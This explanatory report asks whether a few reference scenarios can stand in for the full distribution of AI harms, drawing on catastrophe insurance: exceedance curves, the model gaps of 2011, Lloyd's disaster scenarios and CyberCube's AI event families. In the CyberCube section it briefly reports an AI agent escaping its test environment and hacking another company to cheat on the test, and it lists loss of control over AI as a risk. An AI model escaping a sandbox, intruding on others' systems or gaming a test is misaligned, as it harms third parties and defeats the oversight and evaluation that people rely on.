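# Can a few reference scenarios represent the full range of AI harms?

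## What it means for scenarios to stand in for a distribution

When insurers, regulators and developers plan for catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI), they often reason from a handful of described events. For example, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI on how to insure AI agents, lists three kinds of catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models: the collapse of critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, which the risk-modelling company CyberCube wrote for insurers and brokers, lists six "AI Event Families".

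AI could do harm in far more ways than a list of three or six scenarios can cover. A short list is useful only if people can study the listed events and draw conclusions about the unlisted ones, especially the rare and very large ones. Long before AI developers did, catastrophe insurers, nuclear engineers and scenario planners had to decide when such conclusions are sound. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from risk analysis.

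### Risk as a curve

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk by asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each set of answers is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the full set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. A *harm distribution* is this set for harms of one kind, with the size and probability of every possible harm. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

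The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the remaining terms. An insurer's AI losses come from only five classes of event, with no variation within each class.

| Class of event | Times per year | Loss ($ million) | Times per year for a loss at least this large | Return period (years) | Share of average annual loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot misadvises customers | 0.2 | 10 | 0.275 | 3.6 | 2 |
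| AI agent deletes client records | 0.05 | 50 | 0.075 | 13 | 2.5 |
| AI provider fails for a week | 0.02 | 200 | 0.025 | 40 | 4 |
| AI-assisted cyberattack on many clients | 0.004 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 200 | 4 |
| AI-assisted release of a pathogen | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 5 |

The fourth column is a running total of the frequencies, starting from the bottom row, as Kaplan and Garrick did with probabilities. Plotted against the size of the loss, it makes an *exceedance curve*, which shows how often to expect a loss of at least a given size. In the example, losses of $200 million or more are expected 0.025 times a year. Catastrophe modellers usually draw two such curves, one for the largest single event in a year and one for the year's total, and Humphreys (2021) compares ways to construct them.

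The *return period* is the inverse of that frequency. A loss of $1 billion or more comes 0.005 times a year, so $1 billion is the 1-in-200-year loss. The phrase sounds like a timetable, but it isn't one. Verisk's *Summary EP table*, part of the documentation for a catastrophe model, defines a 20-year loss as an amount with a 5% chance of being equalled or exceeded in a year. To find such figures, modellers can simulate many years and rank the losses: in a catalogue of 10,000 simulated years, as Verisk's *Combining Loss Metrics* explains, the 40th largest loss is the 250-year loss. (Frequency and probability are not quite the same thing, but Haugen and Rausand, in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, note that the two numbers converge once the frequency is below about 0.01 a year.)

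*Average annual loss* is each event's yearly frequency multiplied by its loss, summed over all events, which here comes to $17.5 million. Sly and Ma (2013), in *FAQs About Average Annual Loss*, describe it as the mean of the exceedance distribution and warn against confusing it with a one-year return-period loss, which an insurer should expect to meet or exceed every year. Few years have losses near the average, and the imaginary insurer has no loss at all in about three years out of four.

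The *tail* is the far end of the distribution, where the rare, very large harms are. The pathogen release makes up less than half a percent of the events in the table but accounts for 29% of the average annual loss.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the average a poor summary of risk, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same average. In the table, the week-long failure and the mass cyberattack each contribute $4 million a year, yet an insurer with $500 million of capital would survive only one of them. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the whole curve, and then, because nobody knows the curve exactly, as a family of curves. A short list of scenarios therefore has to represent both the curve and the uncertainty about it.

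### Why a scenario can only represent a class

A *scenario* is a described course of events that ends in harm. In an industrial example from Haugen and Rausand, gas leaks from a flange, the alarm sounds, the shutdown system fails, the gas ignites, and firefighting equipment puts the fire out within about an hour. Nobody is hurt, but production stops for 20 days. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, where they define a scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from one hazard to one concrete harm.

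The more precisely a scenario describes a chain of events, the less likely that exact chain becomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) reprints a scenario that the US Treasury sent to insurers, in which a car bomb explodes at the corner of two named streets in Atlanta at 11:00 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind blows from the southwest. Suppose one such bomb had been certain to go off in some American city during 2023. If every hour of the year were equally likely, the scenario would have a 1 in 8,760 chance of naming the right hour. If there were also fifty equally likely cities, its chance of naming both the right hour and the right city would be 1 in 438,000. The street corner, the size of the charge and the weather would still have to match.

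A scenario that specifies an exact value of a continuous quantity, such as an amount of caesium, has zero probability; only a range of values can have a positive probability. Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) makes this point about the long-range emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used. Each scenario was in effect a single line through a space of possible futures. Their developers had offered several reasons for not assigning them probabilities but, as far as the workshop's organisers knew, had never given the strictly correct one, which is that a single line has zero probability. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, writes that probabilities attach to "cones or regions (but not to lines)".

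A useful probability applies to a *scenario class*, a group of similar courses of events that one scenario is meant to represent. "A radiological bomb in the centre of a large American city next year" is a class. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that the "scenarios" in their tables were really categories, such as "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. They added that the categories must not overlap, or the same event would count twice.

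A class of harm such as "AI-assisted biological attack" has a probability, at least in principle, but no definite loss, since such attacks could kill nobody or millions. A fully described attack has a loss that an underwriter can work out, but almost no chance of happening exactly as described. An analyst who multiplies the probability of the class by the loss from one described attack is assuming that this attack represents the class, and needs to defend that assumption.

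A *reference scenario* is one chosen in advance and given to everyone as a common basis for estimating, testing or planning. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes one example, the Treasury's 2026 scenario, in which terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. Every participating insurer estimates its losses from that event. Haugen and Rausand use the term more strictly, for a scenario that *is* representative of a set of likely accidents. They also distinguish it from the worst-case scenario, which is the most harmful one physically possible, and the worst credible scenario, which is the most harmful one that is still plausible. The wider sense of "reference scenario" is better here because it leaves open whether a scenario represents anything beyond itself.

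### Three jobs for a list

People ask short lists to do at least three different jobs, and the requirements differ.

Estimating total risk is the most demanding task because it requires a frequency and a range of losses for every class that matters, plus some allowance for the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls on modelling firms and public authorities to quantify AI scenarios as well as describe them, including 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year losses, and says the industry needs many such scenarios. Strictly, though, a 1-in-250-year loss is a point on a curve of loss sizes and their probabilities, not a property of a single scenario. Each scenario would need to represent a whole class, with its own frequency and spread of losses.

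We can test whether an institution would survive a crisis without knowing how likely the crisis is. In 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, put 25 large insurers through one simulated financial and operational crisis. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), the sector met its solvency requirements but relied heavily on reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy) and on support from parent groups. That result is useful even if the crisis was very unlikely. Rees reports in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) that the Bank is now considering a stress test of AI's effect on the sector. A scenario for this kind of test has to be severe and target the institution's weaknesses, so a typical scenario would be a bad choice.

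The third use of scenarios is to prepare people to respond. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers approved "tabletop" drills, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency, for attacks on banks carried out with frontier AI (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). A drill can help even if the rehearsed attack never comes, provided that the real one calls for some of the same decisions. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that the Treasury's invented attacks would be useful even if no insurer ever costed them, because working through a catastrophe prompts people to think of countermeasures.

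A scenario's success for one purpose is poor evidence that it will work for another. For example, the pathogen release in the table above, used alone, is an excellent test of whether an insurer with $2 billion of capital would survive, but it badly underestimates total risk. It accounts for $5 million of a $17.5 million average annual loss, so an insurer that used it to set premiums would lose money steadily.

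The opposite list contains everything except the pathogen. Its *coverage*, the share of the harm distribution that falls in classes on the list, is over 99% by frequency and 71% by expected loss. That may be good enough for a rough price. But the largest loss on the list is $1 billion, so the same insurer would pass every test on it and still become insolvent when the pathogen came. The 1-in-200-year loss also drops from $1 billion to $200 million, because without the pathogen, losses of $1 billion come only once in 250 years. With a smoother curve, it would still drop, but less abruptly.

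### The argument for short lists

The case for letting a few scenarios represent the whole distribution has four premises.

1. Most of the harm that matters for the decision runs through a few mechanisms.
2. Experts can name those mechanisms in advance.
3. Each chosen scenario is typical of its class.
4. Users treat the list as a sample and not as the whole.

An estimate of total risk needs the full range of scenarios. A survival test can leave out typical scenarios, and a drill can leave out most scenarios as long as the skills it teaches transfer to the ones it omits.

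Analysts with more scenarios than time work on the assumption that a few mechanisms account for most of the harm. Touzet and colleagues advise them to start by quantifying the scenarios likely to contribute most to the overall risk. Engineers have tools for finding these scenarios, such as fault trees, which trace a failure back to the smallest combinations of causes sufficient to produce it. Which harms matter also depends on the decision. For example, an insurer with $500 million of capital that worries only about ruin can ignore three of the table's five rows. The assumption fails if many mechanisms, each too minor to be listed, together account for a large share of the harm that bears on the decision.

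When experts try to name the mechanisms beforehand, their lists overlap. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, gives four illustrative classes: disruption of critical infrastructure, compromise of energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. GovAI's three share at least infrastructure and biology with these. An AI-designed disease also comes first in *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), a news story for general readers. The overlap may mean that experts see the same dangers independently, or only that they read each other's work.

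*Dark Speculation* sorts catastrophes into those already observed, those so far only imagined, and those known to God alone, and it holds that nobody can anticipate every pathway to extreme harm from AI. But the premise doesn't require every pathway. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) defined risk as the complete set of triplets, then softened "complete" to mean all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". A forgotten scenario may still be an important one. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased a critic of reactor safety studies who worried only about the scenarios the analysts hadn't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and proposed an explicit "other" category with its own probability. The premise would fail if a large share of catastrophic harm came from mechanisms missing from the lists that experts drew up beforehand.

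A scenario cannot stand in for its class in an estimate of total risk if losses within the class vary so much that the scenario lies far from the class average. Suppose a class contains ten equally likely variants, nine costing $1 billion and one costing $91 billion. The average is $10 billion, but a careful expert asked for a typical case will describe one of the nine, and so understate the average by a factor of ten. Splitting the class into narrower ones reduces the problem but makes the list of scenarios longer.

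The last premise is that users will treat the list as a sample. Those who do should remember that it is not a random one. Experts picked the scenarios because they were vivid, severe or easy to cost, so the usual statistical rules for reasoning from a sample to a population do not apply. Many users may not treat the list as a sample at all. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making observed that when forecasters of energy use and prices attach cautions to their figures, many users soon drop the cautions and treat the figures as predictions. A catastrophe scenario, such as a bomb in Atlanta at 11:00 a.m., is harder to mistake for a prediction. The more likely mistake is to treat a list of such scenarios as a complete inventory. The premise would fail if evidence showed that people who receive such a list give too little weight to whatever is not on it, or prepare only for what is.

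## Simulated event sets in catastrophe insurance

Insurers who cover hurricanes and earthquakes usually use a *stochastic event set*, a large catalogue of simulated events with a frequency for each, rather than a handful of scenarios. A computer model turns the catalogue into an exceedance curve. This is about as close as anyone has come to describing the full distribution of harm from catastrophes, so it is a good benchmark for short lists of scenarios, although the catalogues also have gaps.

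### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

The steps are much the same for every peril. The description below follows the order Verisk gives for its own models and uses an invented house and storm as an example.

1. Modellers generate a catalogue of plausible events, each with a place, a severity and a frequency. One of them is a hurricane that comes ashore near the house.
2. The model computes how intense the hazard is at each affected site. At the house, the wind reaches 180 km/h.
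3. The model matches those intensities to the exposed property, using each building's location, replacement cost, use and construction. The house is timber and would cost $400,000 to replace.
4. A vulnerability curve converts intensity into damage as a share of replacement cost. If the curve gives 15% for a timber house in that wind, the damage is $60,000.
5. The model applies the terms of the policy. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer owes $50,000.
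6. The model adds up what the insurer owes on every policy the hurricane touches, then repeats the exercise for every other event in the catalogue.

*Taking a Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* (2012), by AIR Worldwide, a modelling company in the Verisk group, uses the example of a 10,000-year hurricane catalogue. The catalogue contains 10,000 versions of the coming year, not a forecast of the next 10,000 years. AIR's software ranks the losses from those years to produce the exceedance curve.

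The historical record limits how often modellers can have simulated hurricanes reach each stretch of coast and how strong those hurricanes can be when they arrive. Florida also has a public commission that, according to Insurance Journal, has audited hurricane loss models since 1995 and currently accepts seven, one of them from a public university. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *KCC Professional Team Report* (2025) shows that one modelling firm, KCC, has to fit the storms' maximum wind speed, the radius at which it occurs, their forward speed and the direction of their tracks to the data.

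Still, a few seasons of weather can change the results substantially, even for hurricanes, which have a long record, well-understood physics and outside auditors. According to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025), Verisk added the storms of 2021 and 2022 to its historical record and updated its catalogue, and that change alone raised the modelled average annual loss for Florida by 7.7%. When the auditors asked about changes of up to 25% in several counties, Verisk attributed the increase to Hurricanes Ian and Nicole, which both struck in 2022.

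### Ten events worked by hand

A catalogue of ten events is small enough to work through on paper. The events below are invented and independent of one another.

| Event | Times per year | Loss ($bn) | Share of average annual loss ($bn) | Times per year for a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.258 |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.158 |
| C | 0.04 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.108 |
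| D | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.068 |
| E | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.068 |
| F | 0.01 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.028 |
| G | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.018 |
| H | 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| I | 0.002 | 300 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| J | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

The fourth column adds up to an average annual loss of $3.6bn. Event J, which happens once in a thousand years, accounts for more than a quarter of it.

The last column is the exceedance curve. It falls in steps because there are only ten events, so the 1-in-100-year loss is the largest loss that is equalled or exceeded at least 0.01 times a year. Losses of $40bn or more occur 0.018 times a year and losses of $100bn or more only 0.008 times, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $40bn. By the same rule, the 1-in-200-year loss is $100bn, because 0.008 is above 0.005 and the next step, 0.003, is below it. The 1-in-500-year loss is $300bn. Three scenarios meant to replace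 the catalogue would have to preserve these figures, or at least the ones that matter for the decision.

These return periods are for single events. If the events occur at random at the stated rates, about 77% of years have none and just under 3% have two or more. An insurer that needs the year's total loss has to simulate whole years, because two moderate disasters can cost as much as one large one.

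A simulation can miss rare events if it covers too few years. In a run of 1,000 years, event J has a 37% chance of never occurring, in which case the average annual loss would come out at around $2.6bn. In a run of 10,000 years, J should occur about ten times, and the chance of missing it is roughly 1 in 22,000.

Simulating more years, even a million, makes the estimates more precise but does not correct the error from leaving an event out of the catalogue. Suppose the modellers had overlooked event K, which costs $200bn and happens 0.005 times a year. Including K raises the average annual loss to $4.6bn, the 1-in-100-year loss from $40bn to $100bn, and the 1-in-200-year loss from $100bn to $200bn.

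### The gaps of 2011

Insurers faced several such events in 2011. In February an earthquake wrecked the centre of Christchurch, New Zealand. In March a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's Tohoku region caused a tsunami that flooded the coast, and later that year floods swamped seven industrial estates in central Thailand.

The modelling companies did have earthquake models for Japan. Tabucchi and Grossi (2012) report in *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response* that Risk Management Solutions (RMS), where they worked, had put the largest credible earthquake on that section of the undersea trench at magnitude 8.3. Magnitude is logarithmic, so a 9.0 releases about eleven times as much energy as an 8.3. AIR's head of research, Jayanta Guin, told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that AIR's model had not allowed for a 9.0 either.

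The tsunami was missing altogether. Guin and Belambe (2013), both of AIR, write that no model available in 2011 could have prepared insurers for it, and RMS mapped the flooded area only after the event. RMS's models of natural perils also left out nuclear consequences, so they did not cover the accident at Fukushima. RMS already modelled damage to nuclear plants, but only in its terrorism models, as the result of sabotage.

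The Christchurch earthquake occurred on a fault that nobody had identified. Much of the damage came from liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet, sandy ground behave like a liquid. AIR's earthquake model for New Zealand did not explicitly include this effect, although local officials knew about the danger. *Extreme events and insurance* (Courbage and Stahel, 2012) reports that the city council mapped liquefaction risk in detail in 2004 and apparently went to court, without success, to stop housing in some of the worst areas.

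Scientists also knew that Thailand was prone to flooding. AIR Worldwide lists nine significant flood years there between 1942 and 2011. But the property at risk had changed because manufacturers had moved into industrial parks built on former rice paddies. Fewer than 1% of Thai households had flood insurance, so nearly all the insured loss came from factories and their supply chains. No commercial model covered flooding in Thailand. Guin and Belambe explain that flood models take years to build and need very detailed data, which suggests that modellers had left Thailand out more because of cost and priorities than ignorance.

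AIR calculated that its models covered 82% of the world's insured losses from natural catastrophes in 2011. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, put those losses at close to $110bn, so the unmodelled 18% was about $20bn, including $12bn from the Thai floods.

The true unmodelled share was probably higher. AIR wrote in its 2012 paper that its models covered "events" representing over 80% of losses, but AIR Worldwide (2013) described the same result as coverage of "perils and regions". If AIR counted Tohoku as one modelled event, the 82% includes tsunami damage that its model could not produce. AIR Worldwide's *Tohoku Earthquake* (2011), an estimate from two weeks after the disaster, puts the tsunami loss at $8.0bn to $9.7bn, out of an insured total of $20bn to $30bn. Adding the tsunami loss to the $20bn already counted as unmodelled would raise the share to between 25% and 27%. Liquefaction would raise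 it further, but Courbage and Stahel divide the Christchurch losses by who paid, not by cause, so their totals don't show by how much.

The year 2011 was not unusual by AIR's own count. The share its models covered was 59% in 2002 and 75% in 2009. Those figures overstate the coverage of the models insurers had at the time, because AIR applied its 2012 models to the earlier years.

AIR argued that insurers should have been ready for the year's total, because its global exceedance curve gives an insured loss of $110bn or more a return period of about 15 years. But the $110bn includes losses from perils that the curve leaves out, and AIR acknowledges that the real probability of any given loss is higher than its curve implies. An insurer with business all over the world could therefore estimate the size of a bad year roughly correctly while being wrong about its cause. A local insurer did not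 have the protection of a worldwide business. AIR noted that no company became insolvent from the year's losses, but AMI, New Zealand's second-largest insurer, had about 35% of the residential market in Christchurch and needed the government to make NZ$500 million available to it.

### What insurers changed

The modellers then began to fill the gaps they had just discovered. The chief research officer of RMS said in PropertyCasualty360's *Cat modelers reassess quake tsunami risks after Japan event* (2011) that earthquake models would have to include tsunamis. AIR added liquefaction to its Australian model in 2012 and announced a Japanese model for 2013 that would include both liquefaction and tsunamis. In Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Aftershocks and the lessons learned*, Guin drew the wider lesson that researchers cannot rely on historical data alone to judge the risk of large earthquakes.

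Insurers changed their underwriting before the new models were ready. Swiss Re was changing its underwriting standards as well as recalibrating its model, according to Canadian Underwriter's *March 2011 Tokohu earthquake results in recalibration of models underwriting standards* (2012). The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2012) saw insurers and reinsurers adopt more customised approaches to assessing risk at the January renewals. In Thailand, according to Courbage and Stahel, insurers separated flood cover from general industrial policies, raised rates by up to 30% and in some cases capped flood cover at 20% of the sum insured. One French state-backed reinsurer stopped underwriting in Thailand, New Zealand and Australia. New Zealand's public earthquake insurer tripled its levy.

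Limits on cover reduce an insurer's maximum flood loss even if nobody knows how often floods will occur. An insurer that caps flood claims at 20% of the sum insured cuts its worst possible flood loss by four-fifths. The policyholder bears any loss above the cap.

In a guide summarised by Latchman (2014), the Association of British Insurers advises insurers to search systematically for "non-modelled risks" and to quantify them with expert judgement, statistics, maps of exposed property or an extension of an existing model. It recommends that they then enter the result explicitly in the models they use to set capital. This amounts to a *residual category*, like the "other" entry that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, although here insurers must find and name the risks before they can estimate them.

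AIR began writing extreme-loss scenarios to run alongside its catalogues. Guin and Belambe say that no list of such scenarios can be exhaustive and that nobody can estimate the likelihood of the events on it. So even a company with 10,000 simulated years found a short list useful for thinking through events outside its catalogue.

Fifteen years later, Swiss Re's *From peril to system* argued that every major catastrophe of the past two decades had revealed a blind spot. COVID-19, which cost insurers an estimated $40bn to $50bn or more, showed that businesses could suffer huge interruptions without any physical damage. Swiss Re now puts the insured loss from the Thai floods at about $20bn, well above its original figure, which would make the unmodelled share for 2011 even larger.

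### Event sets without physics

Hurricane modellers can use meteorology and rely on next year's storms resembling last year's. People who model terrorism, cyberattacks and legal liability have to find substitutes for both. Lloyd's *Non Natural Catastrophe Market Themes Best Practice 2023* (2023) states that insurers find these risks harder to understand and quantify because they come in many types and often change fast.

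For terrorism, the simplest substitute is a list of targets. Guin and Belambe describe an analysis in which the insurer picks a landmark in London, draws concentric rings around it and assumes a damage ratio for each ring, such as 85% of replacement cost within the first 100 metres and 60% or less farther out. The steps after the event are the same as for a hurricane, but the user chooses the target, and the analysis produces a loss without a frequency. An insurer can use that loss to check whether it has too many policies on one street, but cannot plot it as a point on an exceedance curve.

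Cyber modellers link losses through shared dependencies rather than location. In *Machine State of Mind*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum describe the framework behind the catalogue of cyber catastrophes at CyberCube, where they work. Each event has an attacker, a set of techniques, a single point of failure and an impact. The single point of failure is like the coastline in a hurricane model, because companies that all rely on one cloud provider can suffer losses together, just as houses on one beach can. Modelling these shared losses requires knowing which companies rely on each point of failure.

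Liability catastrophes are harder to model because they tend not to repeat. Insurers paid billions of dollars for asbestos claims, but most policies now exclude asbestos and people have learned to avoid it. Bodoff, Dynda and colleagues (2023), in *An Actuarial Approach to Stochastic Modeling of Casualty Catastrophe (Cat) Risk*, call the risk "shape-shifting". To model it, they collected past events that cost insurers more than $100 million in today's money and affected more than one "tower", the stack of policies covering one insured. They sorted these events into deliberately broad scenarios. The fire at the MGM Grand Hotel became "Building Fire", and the fall of WorldCom became "Firm Financial Collapse".

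For each simulated year, the program draws the number of times each scenario occurs from a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent events that arrive at a steady average rate), using the historical frequency as the average. If a scenario occurs, each relevant policy has some probability of a claim, which is higher for large companies and in litigious countries. The program draws the size of each claim from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and applies the policy terms. It also lets the claim probabilities rise or fall together, so that one building collapse or product scandal can be much worse than another.

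Bodoff and colleagues estimated a 1-in-250-year loss of $345bn for a portfolio built to resemble the whole American market. They suggest comparing this with the estimate of about $141bn that D'Arcy published in 2016. Seven years of growth and inflation may explain part of the difference, but seem very unlikely to explain all of it.

The broad categories are a sensible way to handle risks that change, since "Construction Materials" can cover the next defective product as well as the last one. But they cannot produce a liability disaster with no precedent of any kind. The checks that Bodoff and colleagues describe would not detect that problem, because they compare the model's output with historical losses, which also supplied the model's frequencies and claim sizes. A model could therefore pass these checks easily and still omit a future disaster like asbestos.

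### CyberCube's six AI event families

Insurers have even less loss history for AI than for liability. On 1 September, CyberCube (2026) announced six event families meant to help insurers anticipate where AI-driven losses will fall. Laux and colleagues define each family by what goes wrong and illustrate it with real incidents.

| Family | What goes wrong | An incident that Laux and colleagues cite |
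|---|---|---|
| 1. Media, regulatory and protected information | The way an AI system gathers data or produces output breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors over pirated books |
| 2. Output generation failure | The system gives bad information to a person, who acts on it | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a report of about A$440,000 with invented citations |
| 3. Automated decision failure | The system itself makes a bad decision | An Air Canada chatbot's offer of a refund that did not exist |
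| 4. AI physical perils | A bad decision has physical consequences, by accident or through malice | A $243 million award against Tesla after a fatal crash |
| 5. Adversarial exploitation | AI creates new ways to exploit people and machines | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
| 6. Supply chain and dependency failure | A model, or something it depends on, fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release |

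The families classify causes but do not include frequencies or modelled losses. The only dollar figures are the costs of particular past incidents, which are weak evidence about the tail of the loss distribution. Laux and colleagues subtitle their work "A Framework for Quantifying AI-Driven Insurance Risk", but they do not yet quantify that risk, and they present the families as a foundation for others to build on.

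For now, they offer insurers a blank grid with the six families down the side and eleven types of policy across the top. Each insurer marks whether its own policies cover, exclude or don't mention each family. The exercise is worthwhile because an insurer can discover, without needing a probability, that six of its policies don't mention the same event.

To turn the families into an event set, a modeller would have to split them into much narrower scenario classes before attaching rates. Family 4 contains both spoiled goods and AI-designed biological agents. Family 3 contains both the airline refund and a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. No single loss could represent either family, and an average would be close to meaningless. The families also do not separate out the catastrophes on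 GovAI's list, since attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons both fall within Family 4.

The families' boundaries also need work to meet Kaplan and Garrick's rule against overlap. When an employee leaks private data into a public AI model, CyberCube assigns the leak to Family 1 if it was accidental and to Family 5 if it was malicious. Yet Laux and colleagues themselves observe that AI blurs the line between malicious and accidental acts. The Air Canada case could belong in Family 2 as easily as in Family 3, because the chatbot gave a customer false information. Such overlaps matter little in a grid about policy wording, but they would distort a sum of frequencies.

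Family 6 seems closest to something a catastrophe modeller could use, because many companies depend on the same few AI models and could lose service at the same time. But even for this family, there is little exposure data. Laux and colleagues note that an external scan can detect that a company uses Claude but cannot easily determine what the company uses it for, which a modeller would need to know to estimate the loss from an outage.

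## Short scenario lists in insurance, and a proposal for AI

Lloyd's of London uses both simulated event sets and a short list of scenarios, so its practice shows what a list can add when a model already exists. Lloyd's is a market of separate insurers, called syndicates, each with its own capital. A shared Central Fund can pay claims if a syndicate cannot. Because one disaster could hit many syndicates at once, Lloyd's has them all estimate their losses from the same hypothetical disasters, then adds up the estimates.

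### Twenty disasters

In 2026 every Lloyd's syndicate has to estimate what twenty scenarios would cost it. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists windstorms in Florida, the Gulf of Mexico, Europe and Japan, earthquakes in California, Japan and the New Madrid zone of the central United States, a flood in Britain, terrorism and cyber risks. For the big natural disasters, Lloyd's sets the insured loss to the whole industry, such as $134bn for a windstorm that strikes Miami-Dade and $113bn onshore alone for one in the Gulf of Mexico.

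A fixed industry loss gives each syndicate a starting point for estimating its own loss. If it insures 0.1% of the property that the Miami storm damages, its share is about $134 million before reinsurance. Lloyd's *April 2005 Realistic Disaster Scenarios* (2005) allowed market-share estimates of this kind, as well as results from commercial catastrophe models.

Lloyd's leaves two of the twenty scenarios, Alternative A and Alternative B, for each syndicate to devise. They must represent the syndicate's largest accumulations of risk that the rest of the list does not cover. They can cover unusual business, such as a large number of policies on Thai factories, but only if someone at the syndicate has already noticed the danger.

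Lloyd's uses the list alongside models and does not try to estimate total risk from it. Under its guidance for business plans, *2026 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2025), syndicates report the modelled total natural catastrophe losses that they expect to reach or exceed in one year out of 30, for the whole world and for American windstorms and North American earthquakes. For terrorism, cyber, liability, marine and aviation risks, they report losses from named scenarios. They also send Lloyd's their simulated natural catastrophe losses, and their average and 1-in-200-year catastrophe losses are used to calculate capital.

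The scenarios mainly serve to limit how much a syndicate can lose at once. Before reinsurance, its estimated loss from most of them may not exceed 80% of its required capital plus expected profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30%, so a syndicate with $100 million of capital and profit may have an estimated loss of no more than $30 million from any one of these events, however rare. A separate rule for the tail requires that, for syndicates with their own models, the 1-in-500-year total for claims be no more than 135% of the 1-in-200-year total.

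Scenarios and models are less independent for risks that can't be simulated with physics, such as cyber attacks and terrorism. Syndicates may use scenarios to set the parameters of their models for these risks, and Lloyd's expects the models' forecasts to be consistent with those scenarios. A cyber model built from four scenarios will probably miss whatever the four miss, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is complete.

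Lloyd's is now replacing those four cyber scenarios. According to its *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, people in the market had questioned whether they were appropriate and relevant, and the risks had changed. During 2026, syndicates will estimate their losses under both the old and new sets. If a syndicate looks safe on one set and badly exposed on the other, its result depends on the choice of scenarios.

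### Managing around the named events

Lalonde (2014), writing for AIR Worldwide, warned that a small set of scenarios can create a "false sense of security" if risk managers simply manage around the zones it identifies. AIR sells the alternative, software that Lalonde recommends in the same piece. But the argument is sound, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that severe storms strike two neighbouring counties 0.01 times a year each, and only the first county's storm is on the list. A syndicate with $100 million of capital would lose $30 million in the first storm and $90 million in the second. It passes the 30% test on the listed storm, but the unlisted one would take 90% of its capital. A catalogue that contained both storms would show a 1-in-100-year loss of $90 million. This can happen without anyone cheating, because an underwriter who has reached the limit in one county and still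 has a sales target will look for business in the other.

Lalonde wanted insurers to keep using scenarios, which can be a useful test of a company's resilience. AIR published its own, choosing simulated events that produced a 1-in-100-year loss. It began with places away from the main danger zones, where surprises seemed more likely. Its first scenario was a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Bogotá. A scenario chosen this way at least has a return period, but events missing from the catalogue of simulated events can't be chosen.

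Another defence is to base the scenario on each insurer's own largest exposures. In the Lloyd's aviation scenario, two aircraft collide over a major city, and each syndicate must assume that they belong to the two airlines to which it has the most exposure. A syndicate therefore cannot avoid the scenario by shifting its exposure to other airlines. But syndicates may then be estimating losses from different collisions, so Lloyd's cannot simply add their estimates together to get the market's loss from one event.

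### Katrina

In April 2005 Lloyd's sent its syndicates a list of nineteen scenarios. Nine were compulsory, including a windstorm in the Gulf of Mexico that would cost the industry $60bn. Syndicates had until 8 June to return their best estimates, meant to be neither optimistic nor pessimistic. Julian James, then Lloyd's director of worldwide markets, later recalled in a speech that a number of people had said such a storm "would never happen", according to Insurance Journal.

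Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after the deadline. James said the real loss was close to the scenario's. In September, Insurance Journal reported that Lloyd's first estimate of its own loss was £1.4bn, which Lloyd's called consistent with the scenario, and that it saw no sign that any syndicate would have to stop trading. Lloyd's also cautioned that nobody yet knew the full extent of the damage.

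The list succeeded here as a survival test. Before the storm arrived, syndicates had worked out what a storm of about that size in that region would do to them, including which reinsurers they would have to rely on. It is harder to say how many would otherwise have been in trouble, because some already used sophisticated loss models and there was no comparable market without a list.

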